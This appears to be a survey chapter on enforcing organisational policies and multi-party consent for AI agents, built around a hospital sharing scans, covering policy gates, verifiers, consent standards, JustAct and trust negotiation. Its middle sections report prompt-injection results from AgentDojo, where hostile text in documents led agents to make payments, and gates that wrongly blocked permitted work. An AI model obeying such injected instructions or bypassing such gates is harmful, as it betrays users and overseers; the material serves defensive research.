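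Attacks that used invalid authority or corrupted tools and evidence succeeded most often, and attempts to disrupt the joint work succeeded least often. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most resistant model overall, but no model was the most resistant to all four types of attack. The weak points also differed between domains. Invalid authority was one of the two main problems in software work but caused almost no harm in bidding, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence of a good result in another.

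### Turning a written policy into a gate

If models apply rules unreliably, an obvious remedy is to move the rules into a gate. Somebody then has to translate the written policy into code. *NOMOS* automates most of this in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing the conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. It does this five times, and a later vote drops rules that only a minority of the runs produced.
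3. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects candidates that could not work.
4. Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report on every repair and rejection.

The finished gate runs without a language model. It uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't unlock a tool by claiming that the user has agreed.

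The third step corrects rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them. For example, an online shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their user ID. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look up the ID. No customer could have passed the check, so every conversation would have stalled. The third step removed the two lookup tools from the rule and left the others blocked.

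The hospital would create the same deadlock if it blocked all messages from an institute until the institute proved its accreditation, because the proof arrives in a message. *NOMOS* checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, though, so it would miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

Such errors were common. The third step repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline's policy and 7 of 53 for the shop's. In a separate trial without the checks or the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes, which suggests a better translator would still need checking.

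The developers tested the gates on simulated customer-service conversations, using a small open model as the agent and a separate set of handwritten rules to count violations. Without a gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the airline's records broke a rule, compared with 2.6% with one. In the shop, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The rates without a gate depend on how strictly one reads the policies. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, they drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, but the gate still makes a large difference.

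With blocking, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, yet its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That increase was not statistically significant, but the gain in tasks that succeeded two, three or four times in a row was. Task success in the shop barely changed. A gate like this can't enforce a clause that the language model overlooks, and the model found candidate rules in only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12.

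### Legitimate work that a gate blocks

A rule can pass every structural check and still refuse actions that the policy allows. The airline's policy barred passengers from modifying basic economy flights but let them change cabin if the flights stayed the same, and the compiled rule blocked both.

A worse error came from a phone company's policy that told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch such reversals, *NOMOS* tests the rules on conversations recorded before the gate existed. It flags a rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful conversations. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. The cabin rule stayed below the threshold and went into use.

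The largest losses appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents and messages contain hostile instructions.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team chat (Slack) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

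The gate's main rule lets the agent send things only to recipients the user has named, except that in banking it also allows payees the account has dealt with before. This works for payments, where users usually name the payee. In team chat, however, people routinely ask an agent to open a link that a colleague has posted, and the gate's rule does not distinguish such a link from one planted by an attacker. Chance could explain the losses in banking and travel, but not those in the other two settings.

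Although no attack was counted as successful, hostile text still caused harm in 8 of 288 banking runs by leading the agent to make a payment. The policy allowed these payments because they went to payees already in the account's history. The developers wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves and knew the attacks, so the airline and shop results, which used policies supplied with the benchmark, are better evidence.

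A similar rule at the hospital would suit an agent that sends scans to institutes the staff have named, but it would severely limit an agent that has to answer institutes nobody on the staff has heard of.

### Language models as policy checkers

A second language model could check each call instead of a gate, and might handle unusual cases better. *NOMOS* rebuilt one such checker, PolicyGuard, which reads the whole conversation before every change. Agents completed about as many airline tasks with it as with the gate, but the conversations took 74% longer and the checker needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. When a smaller local model did the checking, agents succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the gate.

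The same team also measured how well a model judges compliance. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the relevant policy clauses and 160 changes that agents had made, then compared the model's verdicts with those of the handwritten rules. The two disagreed in 77 of the 159 cases in which the model returned a verdict. The recorded facts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these. Another 43 depended on how the policy is interpreted, 3 came from mistakes in the handwritten rules, and 1 remained unresolved.

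The model's factual errors made it too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window, and it approved six baggage changes with the wrong charge. The sample deliberately included many violations, so 30 in 159 is not an everyday error rate. Still, ordinary code should handle comparisons such as 23 hours against 24, but the hospital would have to write a clearer policy to resolve the 43 disputes over interpretation.

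### Guiding the agent through the whole workflow

A gate that acts only when the agent attempts a change comes too late for rules about earlier steps, and it can't help an agent that never attempts the change. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses both problems by turning the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. Before the agent answers each user message, a second language model, the verifier, finds the first incomplete step and sends the agent instructions for completing it. A claim of eligibility counts only if a tool result confirms it.

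For the hospital, the steps might be to identify the institute, verify its accreditation, check the retention period, find the scans covered by consent and then transfer them. If the accreditation were missing, the verifier would prompt the agent to request it, whereas a gate would block the transfer when the agent attempted it.

Kang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier on the same airline and shop benchmarks, plus one for phone support. They separated tasks that require the agent to prevent a forbidden change from tasks that require it to complete a permitted one. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts.

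| System | Airline, forbidden | Airline, permitted | Phone support, forbidden | Phone support, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 75.0% | 19.2% | 44.2% | 4.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 19.2% | 48.8% | 2.8% |
| PolicyGuide | 91.7% | 34.6% | 72.1% | 54.9% |

In the airline tasks, PolicyGuard blocked every forbidden change but did not help complete permitted ones. PolicyGuide let a few forbidden changes through but completed many more of the permitted ones. The researchers also tested ToolGuard, which uses compiled code, on these tasks. On a single attempt, it raised the success rate from 87% to 97% on tasks where the change was forbidden, but lowered it from 43% to 21% on tasks where the change was permitted.

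Over all tasks, PolicyGuide averaged 62% across the three benchmarks, compared with 42% without a safeguard. Most of the gain came from the phone-support benchmark, where just over half of the policy's requirements depend on steps being done in a set order. In the shop benchmark, where almost none do, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. PolicyGuide's overall lead over PolicyGuard in the airline benchmark was also too small to distinguish from chance.

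Giving the agent the graph in its prompt without a verifier did not help it complete more permitted changes on any of the three benchmarks, and in the shop it completed far fewer. The agent apparently needed something external to track its progress.

An agent can also reach the right result while skipping required steps. Two of the researchers listed the steps required for phone support and checked 160 runs of each system against the list. PolicyGuide reached the right result by following the required steps in 56% of runs, compared with 18% for the agent without a safeguard and 13% for PolicyGuard.

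The verifier's guidance costs between $0.34 and $0.56 per task and makes conversations take about five and a half times as long. Shop conversations, for example, lasted 194 seconds on average with the guidance and 35 without it.

PolicyGuide is also only advisory. It intercepts a premature change once, but lets it through if the agent immediately tries again. Calls also go through if the verifier fails. When simulated airline customers lied about their eligibility, 8.7% of their attempts succeeded under PolicyGuide, compared with 12.5% under PolicyGuard and 20% without a safeguard. Kang and colleagues suggest that stricter deployments could block repeated attempts, refuse calls when the verifier fails, and use ordinary code for rules that can be stated exactly. The hospital's 12-month limit and its requirement that every scan have a consent on file are both rules of this kind.

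## Consent and permission that depend on several organisations

The hospital can write its 12-month limit into code because it sets that limit itself. A program can also check whether a patient has consented, but it can't consent for the patient.

The institute, the hospital and the patients all have a say in the transfer. The institute, as the requesting agent's principal, has to authorise it to ask for scans and accept terms. The hospital owns the archive and decides who may read from it. The patients decide whether their own scans may leave the hospital. None of them can decide for the others. A patient's consent doesn't give the institute access to the hospital's computers, and the institute's instructions to its agent bind neither the hospital nor the patients. People who share a record may also disagree among themselves, like the people in Such and Criado's photos.

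### When the user agrees and the site owner does not

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can browse and buy through a customer's password-protected Amazon account. The agent's users had given it permission to enter the site, but Amazon had not.

In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies while a case continues. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), once a site bans AI agents from user accounts, further access may be illegal even if the user has allowed it. On that view, an agent needs permission from both the site and the user.

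The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the injunction during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the customer who gives the agent a task is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised computer access, or under a similar California law. This treats the agent more like a browser than a second visitor, so Perplexity would not need its own permission under these two laws.

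Retail Insight Network reports that the court confined its decision to the facts on record and set no general rule for AI agents or for liability under other laws. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The dispute returned to the district court.

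*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A contract claim focuses on what the customer promised rather than on who accessed the computers. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that cited conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". If the contract argument succeeds, customers who send an agent may be giving a permission that they had promised Amazon not to give.

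According to Constantin, Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. A site can't easily apply a separate policy to agents if it can't tell them apart from their users. A patient could cause the same problem at the hospital by giving an agent their patient portal password. The patient is entitled to consent to research on the scan, but that consent doesn't determine whether the hospital has to let software fetch it.

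### Consent that a machine can check

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, sets conditions for consent in Article 7:

- The organisation responsible for the processing must be able to show that the person consented.
- If a written form also covers other matters, the request for consent must stand apart from them and use clear, plain language.
- The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.
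- Anyone judging whether the person consented freely must consider whether a contract or service depended on consent to processing that it didn't need.

Software can store proof of consent and process a withdrawal, but it can't tell whether a patient understood the form or felt free to decline. Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data, and a hospital may sometimes rely on another. The hospital in the example requires consent under its own policy.

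A consent record stores the checkable part of a consent in fields. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a structure for such records in 2023, as ISO/IEC TS 27560. A simplified record for one patient at the hospital could contain the following.

| Field | Patient's choice | What the hospital's agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cancer research | Whether the institute declares the same purpose |
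| Scope | One scan, for accredited institutes only | Whether the request stays within these limits |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 | Whether the date has passed |
| Withdrawal | None so far | Whether the patient has withdrawn since |

The purpose field gives the least protection. The hospital's agent can compare the purpose the institute declares with the one the patient accepted, but it can't check how the institute uses the scan afterwards.

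The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard since 2018, can express terms of use as permissions, prohibitions and duties. A permission to read a scan can be limited by purpose or date and include a duty to delete the scan. The policy's author can specify whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence when they conflict, as in XACML. By default, a conflict voids the whole policy. This is cautious, but a carelessly written prohibition could then cancel terms that nobody disputed.

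ODRL describes terms without collecting anybody's agreement to them. User-Managed Access (UMA), a protocol that the industry group Kantara Initiative completed in 2018, deals with an owner who isn't online when the request arrives. The owner sets conditions in advance on an authorisation server, which applies them later. With a patient as the owner of a scan, a request would go as follows:

1. The institute's agent asks the hospital's archive for the scan.
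2. The archive reports the attempt to the patient's authorisation server and receives a ticket. It passes the ticket and the server's address to the agent.
3. The agent takes the ticket to the server and adds whatever evidence the server wants, such as the institute's accreditation.
4. The server compares the request with the patient's conditions. It issues a token, asks for more evidence, refuses, or replies that it is waiting for the patient to decide.
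5. The agent repeats its request with the token, and the archive checks the token before it releases the scan.

UMA's reply that a request is waiting for the patient is the "pending" answer that FIPA's vocabulary lacked. The token represents only the patient's permission, so the hospital can still apply its retention limit. UMA does not specify how to express a patient's conditions, but ODRL or a consent record could be used for this.

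A withdrawal takes effect at the next access if the archive checks every token with the server. If the archive only checks the token's signature and date, the institute can keep using the token until it expires. For 5,000 scans, the institute's agent might also have to deal with several authorisation servers, because UMA doesn't require all patients to use the same one.

### Supplying a detail and approving an action

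A user who answers an agent's question hasn't necessarily approved what the agent does next. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates answering from approving for agents that serve a single user. Its COMMIT operation records a detail or limit the user has stated, such as a travel date or a maximum price. Its CONFIRM operation records that the user has seen a particular action with its consequences and approved it.

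Suppose a traveller wants to spend a nonrefundable $500 certificate on a $348 fare. Naming the flight and the certificate gives the agent the booking details, but the agent may book only after the traveller has also approved forfeiting the remaining $152. That approval covers only the current version of the booking. If the fare fell to $300, the agent would have to ask again because the loss would grow to $200.

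The system stores the user's instructions, the evidence from trusted sources and the values that follow from them as nodes in a graph. Each derived value v gets its authority in one of three ways:

Inherit: auth(v) = avail(v) × A(v)

Bounded: auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × A(v)

Confirm: auth(v) = avail(v) × q(v)

Each term is 0 or 1. The term avail(v) is 1 if the value v is up to date, and A(v) is 1 if the user has authorised everything that v's authority depends on. The term b(v) is 1 if v is within a stated limit, and q(v) is 1 if the user has approved exactly this value. With a price cap of $100, a quote of $80 passes the bounded test, and the agent doesn't need to ask the user again. A quote of $120 is up to date but fails the test, so the agent has to disclose the extra $20 and ask the user to raise the cap.

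Before an action, the system returns one of three decisions. It blocks the action if a business rule forbids it, since no user approval can override such a rule. It authorises the action if nothing is missing. Otherwise it asks for a minimal repair, which leaves out any item that would follow from another. For example, if a missing quote p determines a value d₁, which determines d₂, and the action also needs a separate approval q, the repair contains only p and q.

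A change affects only the approvals that depend on it. If a user booking for two passengers changes passenger B's travel date, the approval for B's old flight is no longer valid, but everything approved for passenger A still is. The researchers tested the system with three language models on airline and shop tasks, and both safety and task success improved. The guarantees assume that the developer's rules are correct, the evidence is trustworthy and the approval screen is accurate. A minimal repair may not produce the shortest conversation.

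At the hospital, a missing accreditation would count as missing evidence, which the agent could fetch from a register. A business rule would block the 24-month request even if the institute approved it. An official's approval to release exactly 4,200 scans is a confirmation, which the official must give again if the set of scans changes. The 800 missing consents fit these categories less well. They are missing authority, but the agent's own user can't supply it, and the graph Wang and colleagues describe doesn't represent other people's approval.

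### JustAct: the actor attaches its justification

*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) assumes that several parties each have their own rules, and that no party can see all of them because the rules themselves can be confidential. For example, a rule that requires Pam's consent before anyone processes a file called cancer_patient_55.csv already reveals something about Pam. An agent therefore has to collect the rules and statements that justify its action and attach them to the action.

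The framework has three main elements. A message is a piece of policy with a named author, and it becomes a statement once the author has issued it. Authors share their statements with whomever they choose. An agreement is a message that the agents have jointly accepted as a basis for action, and everyone must know the current agreements. An action names its actor and carries a payload of messages, one of which is its basis. Esterhuyse and colleagues define permission as follows, where a is the action and c is the current state of the system:

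permitted(c, a) = valid(a) ∧ sourced(c, a) ∧ based(c, a)

- *Valid* means that the messages in the payload, read together as one policy, don't produce an error.
- *Sourced* means that the authors have in fact stated every message in the payload.
- *Based* means that the action's basis is in the payload and is a current agreement.

Each criterion gives someone control. The agents that write an agreement decide what counts as an error. An agent can block any action that requires a statement from it by not making that statement. Because every action must include an agreement, the actor can't leave out the common rules and attach only messages that favour its plan.

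The researchers wrote a policy language for the framework, called Slick. In Slick, the hospital, the institute and the patients could agree on this rule, in which capitalised words stand for any name:

`error if Reader reads (scan Patient) and not Patient says (release (scan Patient) to Reader).`

Two details make the rule hard to evade. First, the system automatically adds Slick's "says" based on the message's author. If the institute states that patient 3 agreed, the payload shows only that the institute said so, and the error remains. The institute also can't write "patient 3 says" in its own message if the agreement treats such imitations as errors, as the agreement in the researchers' case study does. Second, each scan's name contains the patient's name. If a separate statement linked scans to patients, the institute could omit it from its payload, and there would be no patient whose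 agreement the rule could check. The researchers use the same method for tasks, whose names contain the name of the agent in charge.

Suppose the institute wants three scans. Patients 1 and 2 have stated that they release theirs, and patient 3 has stated nothing. The table shows what happens to four possible actions.

| What the institute attaches to its action | Valid | Sourced | Based |
|---|---|---|---|
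| The agreement, both consents and a plan to read all three scans | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus a consent that it attributes to patient 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| An earlier agreement without the consent rule, and the plan to read all three | Yes | Yes | No |
| The current agreement, both consents and a plan to read scans 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the institute reports its consents honestly, the action fails the validity check, because the rule detects a scan without a consent. If it forges the missing consent, the action fails *sourced* instead, and if it tries to avoid the rule, the action fails *based*. Only the last action is permitted. As with a single XACML or Cedar request, one missing consent blocks an action for all 5,000 scans, so the institute itself has to reduce its plan to the 4,200.

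The agreement can contain more rules like this. One could require a statement from the hospital authorising the reader, and another a statement from the accrediting body. The payload would then hold evidence from everyone whose permission counts, and any auditor who sees it and knows the agreements can repeat the check without asking those parties again. Slick always gives the same result for the same policy. A policy that takes too many steps to evaluate (30,000 in the prototype) counts as an error, so every check ends.

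### What later statements and agreements can change

Validity depends only on the payload, so later events can't affect it. An action also stays *sourced*, because an author can't undo having made a statement. But it can stop being *based*, because the agents may replace the agreement it was based on. An action that was ready under the old agreement then needs a new basis, and may need additional statements to be valid under the new rules.

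Auditors judge an action by the agreements in force when it was taken, so a later change of rules can't invalidate what the institute has already done. Esterhuyse and colleagues proved these properties with Rocq, a proof checker. They didn't formalise how Slick works out which facts are true, so users have to trust the program for that part.

The same permanence causes a problem when a patient withdraws consent. Patient 1 can state that the consent no longer applies, but the original consent statement still exists. The institute chooses which statements to attach, so it could attach the consent and leave out the withdrawal. The action would then pass all three criteria, even though the GDPR lets patient 1 withdraw consent at any time.

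The parties could record each withdrawal in the agreement, which the institute can't leave out. But everyone has to synchronise on each change to an agreement, and the researchers expect such changes to be rare, which they would not be with thousands of patients. It would probably be better for the agreement to require a recent statement from a consent register, for instance one dated within the last day, so that an old consent would not be enough on its own. A withdrawal could then take up to a day to stop new transfers, and the parties would still need to decide what happens to work already under way.

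### The Brane case study

To test the framework, the researchers rebuilt Brane, an existing system that runs medical data analyses across hospitals and research centres. In Brane, a driver defines a chain of tasks, a planner assigns the tasks to workers, and a checker at each organisation authorises the use of that organisation's data. The case study has five scenarios with St. Antonius, a Dutch hospital, and SURF, a Dutch research institute. Both contributed to the project behind Brane, but the researchers made up the organisations' behaviour and all the people in the scenarios.

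In the opening scenario an analyst, Amy, wants to know how many patients the hospital has. SURF supplies a counting program, and the hospital states that it controls the patient data. Under the agreement, control extends to anything derived from the data, so Amy needs the hospital's authorisation even to read the number. The hospital runs the count itself because the records are sensitive. It then decides that the number is harmless and authorises Amy to read it. Dan, a troublemaker, also states that he controls the patient data. His statement breaks no rule but has no effect, because nobody has a reason to attach it to an action.

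Another scenario divides the work among more parties. Bob wants to count the patients who have consented to the use of their data, and supplies his own program to filter the records. The hospital won't run a stranger's program. SURF is willing to take that risk, and the hospital trusts SURF with the records, so SURF runs the filter and the hospital does the counting. Each publishes its decision but not its reasons. Brane already allowed this kind of cooperation, and the scenario shows that the rebuilt version does too.

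JustAct also lets an organisation publish part of its policy, which the original Brane couldn't do. The hospital states that highly trusted agents may authorise certain uses themselves, and SURF uses this statement to read patient data without waiting for the hospital. For a task that requires patients' consent, the hospital gives SURF a confidential statement with the names of three patients and a rule that checks for consent reported by a trusted party.

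As printed, that rule contains a mistake. It checks for a trusted report that some patient has consented to the task, but its result doesn't include the patient's name. Once a trusted party has reported Billy's consent, the task counts as having trusted consent, whatever Wally and Berty want. Adding the patient's name to the result would correct this part of the policy. The proofs don't rule out such errors, because they cover the framework and not the policies that people write in it. The hospital in the running example would need to test its rule with one consent missing, as in the table above, and not only with all of them present or absent.

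The last scenario changes the agreement. SURF regains control over its counting program, and the hospital gains a way to mark derived data as harmless, so others can use the patient count without asking. Later an administrator suspects a leak and withdraws all agreements. No action can be *based* after that, so every agent that follows the rules must stop until the administrator has dismissed the alarm and restored the agreement. The prototype still lets agents act without permission, but it records what they did so that auditors can find violations afterwards.

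Esterhuyse and colleagues report several limits of the framework. An actor has to search through combinations of agreements and statements for one that justifies its plan. They expect this to take a lot of computation in general, but didn't measure how much it took in the case study. Because inaction never needs a justification, the framework also can't express a duty to act by a deadline. Like an XACML obligation, it couldn't make the institute delete the scans after 12 months, although it could forbid the institute from reading them after then.

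Privacy is another weakness. SURF has to see the patients' names to know that its action is permitted, and no rule stops it from forwarding the hospital's confidential statement to Dan. The hospital could instead state only that it holds sufficient consent, but auditors would then have to take its word. The researchers suggest that cryptographic methods could eventually let others verify such a claim without seeing the names, but leave this to future work.

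The case study is good evidence that the three criteria can express how real organisations share medical data. It provides much less evidence about how the framework would handle unknown parties on an open network, because the prototype keeps its data in one central store and its agents follow short scripts written for each scenario, with no language model having to find its own justification.

### Checking justifications only afterwards

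Under JustAct, a well-behaved agent must have its justification ready when it acts. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes an older system in which a request for data is assumed always to succeed, and an authority later audits some of the agents and demands a proof that they were allowed to do what they did. This approach is meant for situations in which no trusted component can control access, as when a company already holds someone's private data and that person can only hope that the company follows its own privacy policy.

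Policies travel with the data and can set conditions, which must be true, and obligations, which the agent must fulfil. In one of the paper's examples, people over 21 may drink alcohol if they pay $10. Depending on how the policy is written, one payment may cover a single drink or all of them. Alice pays and then drinks a beer. Her log contains the payment, the beer, and signed facts from a trusted source that she was over 21 and that beer is alcoholic. An auditor can later check whether her proof that she was allowed to drink follows from these entries.

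The two systems also divide responsibility differently. In the audit logic, an agent that receives a policy may rely on it, and the sender has to show that it had the right to send it. If the hospital told the institute that it could read all 5,000 scans, the institute could answer an audit by producing that message, and the auditor would then question the hospital. Under a JustAct agreement with the consent rule, the institute itself would be at fault, because the hospital's message couldn't replace the patients' statements.

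This helps requesters but leaves the patients in a weak position. In the audit logic, whoever creates data owns it by default, and the owner may write any policy for it. The hospital made the scans, so it could justify releasing them without any consent, unless its own policy or additional rules required it.

With auditing afterwards, nobody has to wait. A doctor who needs an unconscious patient's scan can open it at once and explain later. But agents can break the rules and may go unnoticed, since an authority can only judge what it observes and what the agents have logged. Even a reliable, signed log wouldn't undo the release of a scan, so for the 800 patients who never consented, an audit could at best establish who was to blame.

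## Exchanging credentials step by step

The credential that proves the institute's accreditation may be confidential. Suppose it lists the institute's unpublished projects, so the institute will show it only to a hospital that has passed a security audit. The hospital has a certificate to prove this, but the certificate describes its computer systems, so the hospital will show it only to an accredited institute. Each side wants to see the other's credential before showing its own.

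Winsborough, Seamons and Jones (2000), in *Automated Trust Negotiation*, proposed giving each credential its own disclosure policy, which sets out what the other side must show first. A single condition for all of the institute's credentials would not help, because if its agent demanded the audit certificate before showing anything, it would answer every request from the hospital with the same counter-request. Each agent also needs a strategy, which determines what it sends, what it asks for and when it gives up.

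### A worked exchange with four credentials

Suppose each side holds two credentials, one public and one sensitive. The retention limit and the patients' consents are left aside here.

| Item | Owner | What the other side must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Registration as a research body | Institute | Nothing |
| Accreditation | Institute | Audit certificate |
| Operating licence | Hospital | Nothing |
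| Audit certificate | Hospital | Registration |
| The scans | Hospital | Accreditation |

Winsborough and colleagues compared two strategies. Under the eager strategy, each agent sends every credential whose policy the other side has satisfied, without waiting for a request. Under the parsimonious strategy, the agents first exchange only requests, working backwards from the scans until one of them receives a request it can meet unconditionally. They then send the credentials in reverse order.

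| Message | Eager | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institute | Requests the scans and sends its registration | Requests the scans |
| 2. Hospital | Sends its licence and audit certificate | Asks for the accreditation |
| 3. Institute | Repeats the request and sends its accreditation | Asks for the audit certificate |
| 4. Hospital | Gives access | Asks for the registration |
| 5. Institute | | Sends its registration and asks again for the audit certificate |
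| 6. Hospital | | Sends its audit certificate |
| 7. Institute | | Repeats the request and sends its accreditation |
| 8. Hospital | | Gives access |

The eager agents finish sooner, but they disclose all four credentials, including an unneeded licence. The parsimonious agents disclose only three, and none before message 5, when success is already certain if both agents follow the strategy. That guarantee would fail if the hospital collected the registration and then stopped responding.

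Now suppose the hospital shows its audit certificate only to accredited institutes, while the institute won't show its accreditation until it has seen that certificate. Neither can go first. Under the eager strategy, the institute sends its registration, the hospital sends its licence, and the institute gives up because neither can disclose anything more. Under the parsimonious strategy, the two agents keep asking for the same two credentials. They disclose neither, but each learns roughly what the other holds and wants. This can help with a later attempt, although computing exactly which credentials are missing is a separate problem.

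Both strategies come with a limit that tells the agents when to stop. If the requester has c credentials and the responder has s, an eager negotiation takes at most this many messages:

2 × min(c + 1, s + 1)

With two credentials each, the limit is six. The same limit applies to the number of requests in a parsimonious negotiation. If success is possible, the recipient of one of the first six requests must be able to meet it unconditionally. If that is the k-th request, the requester completes its disclosures in message 2k + 1. In the successful run, k was 3, which gives seven messages.

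Under the parsimonious strategy, each party sends no more than necessary at each step, but it can still disclose more in total than it had to. In an example from Winsborough and colleagues, a client holds credentials a, b, c and d, and the service requires either a and d or b and c. The client will show a or b freely, c only in return for the server's credential x, and d only in return for y. The server will give either x or y in return for a or b. If the client opens with a and receives x, it must also send b and c, although b and c alone would have been enough. If it opens with b and receives y, it must also send a and d, although a and d alone would have been enough. Chen, Clarke and colleagues (2004), in *Optimizing Cost-sensitive Trust-negotiation Protocols*, later gave each credential and policy a sensitivity cost and studied how to minimise the total.

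Winsborough and colleagues also sketched a hybrid, in which the owner marks each credential for eager or parsimonious disclosure. The agents try the eager credentials first and turn to the others only if the eager ones aren't enough. This would suit the hospital, which has no reason to hide its operating licence.

### When two different strategies work together

A strategy is complete if it succeeds whenever some permitted sequence of disclosures leads to access. Both strategies are complete when the two agents use the same one. The deadlock is consistent with this because no permitted sequence there leads to access. The proof for the eager strategy uses the fact that, by any given message, eager agents have disclosed everything that agents following another strategy would have disclosed.

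This argument holds only for policies under which an additional credential never reduces access. The hospital therefore can't require that an institute have no record of misconduct, because the institute chooses what to send and would leave the record out. The hospital would have to ask for a certificate of good standing instead.

Organisations that have never dealt with each other may choose different strategies. If the institute is eager and the hospital parsimonious, the institute sends its registration and the hospital replies with a request but no credential. The institute's agent then has no new credentials it can release, so it gives up, even though the same credentials and policies led to access in both runs above.

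In *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation*, Yu, Winslett and Seamons (2001) reported that no two previously proposed strategies could work together. They called two strategies compatible if, when each party uses one of them, the negotiation succeeds whenever a permitted sequence of credential exchanges exists. All strategies in a strategy family are compatible with each other.

Their own family of strategies uses disclosure trees. The requested resource is at the root, and the credentials that would unlock each item are below it. In the successful example, the tree is a single chain from the scans to the accreditation, then the audit certificate, then the registration. A tree is complete when every branch ends in a credential that its owner shows freely. An agent must always disclose enough to leave the other side a tree to extend, and may give up only when no tree can be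 completed. Agents that follow this rule can use different strategies, and can even switch during the negotiation.

Building every possible tree would take exponential time, but some strategies in the family don't need to build them all. TrustBuilder-Simple sends every unlocked credential and the policies for the locked ones. TrustBuilder-Relevant does the same only for credentials that matter to the request, so the hospital's licence would stay private. The computation needed for either strategy grows at most with n × m, where n is the number of credentials and m is the total size of both sides' policies. Yu and colleagues assume that agents may show their policies to anyone, which is often untrue between organisations.

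### What a reply or a silence reveals

Showing a policy can reveal almost as much as showing the credential it protects. Winsborough and Li (2006), in *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation*, give the example of Bob, who has a credential from the US tax authority proving that he has a low income and shows it only to registered nonprofits. When SwampLand, a commercial property website, asks him for proof of low income, his agent replies that SwampLand must first prove it is a nonprofit. Alice has no such credential and therefore no policy for it, so her negotiation fails. SwampLand can now tell which of them has a low income without seeing a credential from either.

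Bob's agent could act as if it had no credential and wait to see whether the website proves its nonprofit status without being asked. But if agents routinely misled each other like this, many negotiations that could have succeeded would fail.

Winsborough and Li's remedy is to attach an acknowledgement policy to an attribute rather than a credential. Alice can have such a policy for low income even though her income isn't low. Both agents then ask SwampLand to prove that it is a nonprofit, and SwampLand learns only that both consider their income private.

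Critics objected that people with nothing to hide wouldn't bother with such policies, so using one would look suspicious. Winsborough and Li reply that whoever defines an attribute should publish a recommended policy for agents to adopt automatically. An agent should also fetch the policy for every attribute the other side asks about, because fetching only some of them could reveal information. The remedy depends on wide adoption, so early users would get less protection.

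Their formal definition of safety compares two sets of credentials, E and E′, that an agent might hold. Let U be the attributes that the other side isn't entitled to know about, because it can't satisfy their acknowledgement policies. The releasable credentials are those that prove nothing in U. A strategy is safe if the following holds for every other party and every pair of sets:

If releasable(E, U) = releasable(E′, U), the agent's replies are the same with E as with E′

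The other party may send any message it can construct without forging a credential. For SwampLand, U contains low income. Bob's set E holds one credential, which is not releasable, and Alice's set E′ is empty, so their agents must give SwampLand identical replies.

The eager strategy passes this test. An eager agent's next message depends only on what the other side has shown and which credentials the agent can release as a result, so adding or removing any other credential can't change the message. When SwampLand shows nothing, Alice's and Bob's agents both send nothing. But eager agents also disclose irrelevant credentials to anyone who qualifies for them. Winsborough and Li therefore proved the same safety property for a family of strategies in which agents show each other acknowledgement policies and disclose only relevant credentials.

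Even if the other side cannot establish any particular attribute, it could still work out that someone holds either a CIA or an NSA credential, without knowing which. A somewhat stricter requirement, that the other side cannot exclude any combination of attributes, still allows shrewd guesses when the only remaining explanation is a very rare set of credentials.

Even the strictest definition doesn't prevent every inference, because people who hold one credential may be more likely to hold another, and one person's attributes may hint at a colleague's. Logical links between attributes also need care. If every accredited institute counts as registered, an institute that admits it isn't registered also reveals that it isn't accredited.

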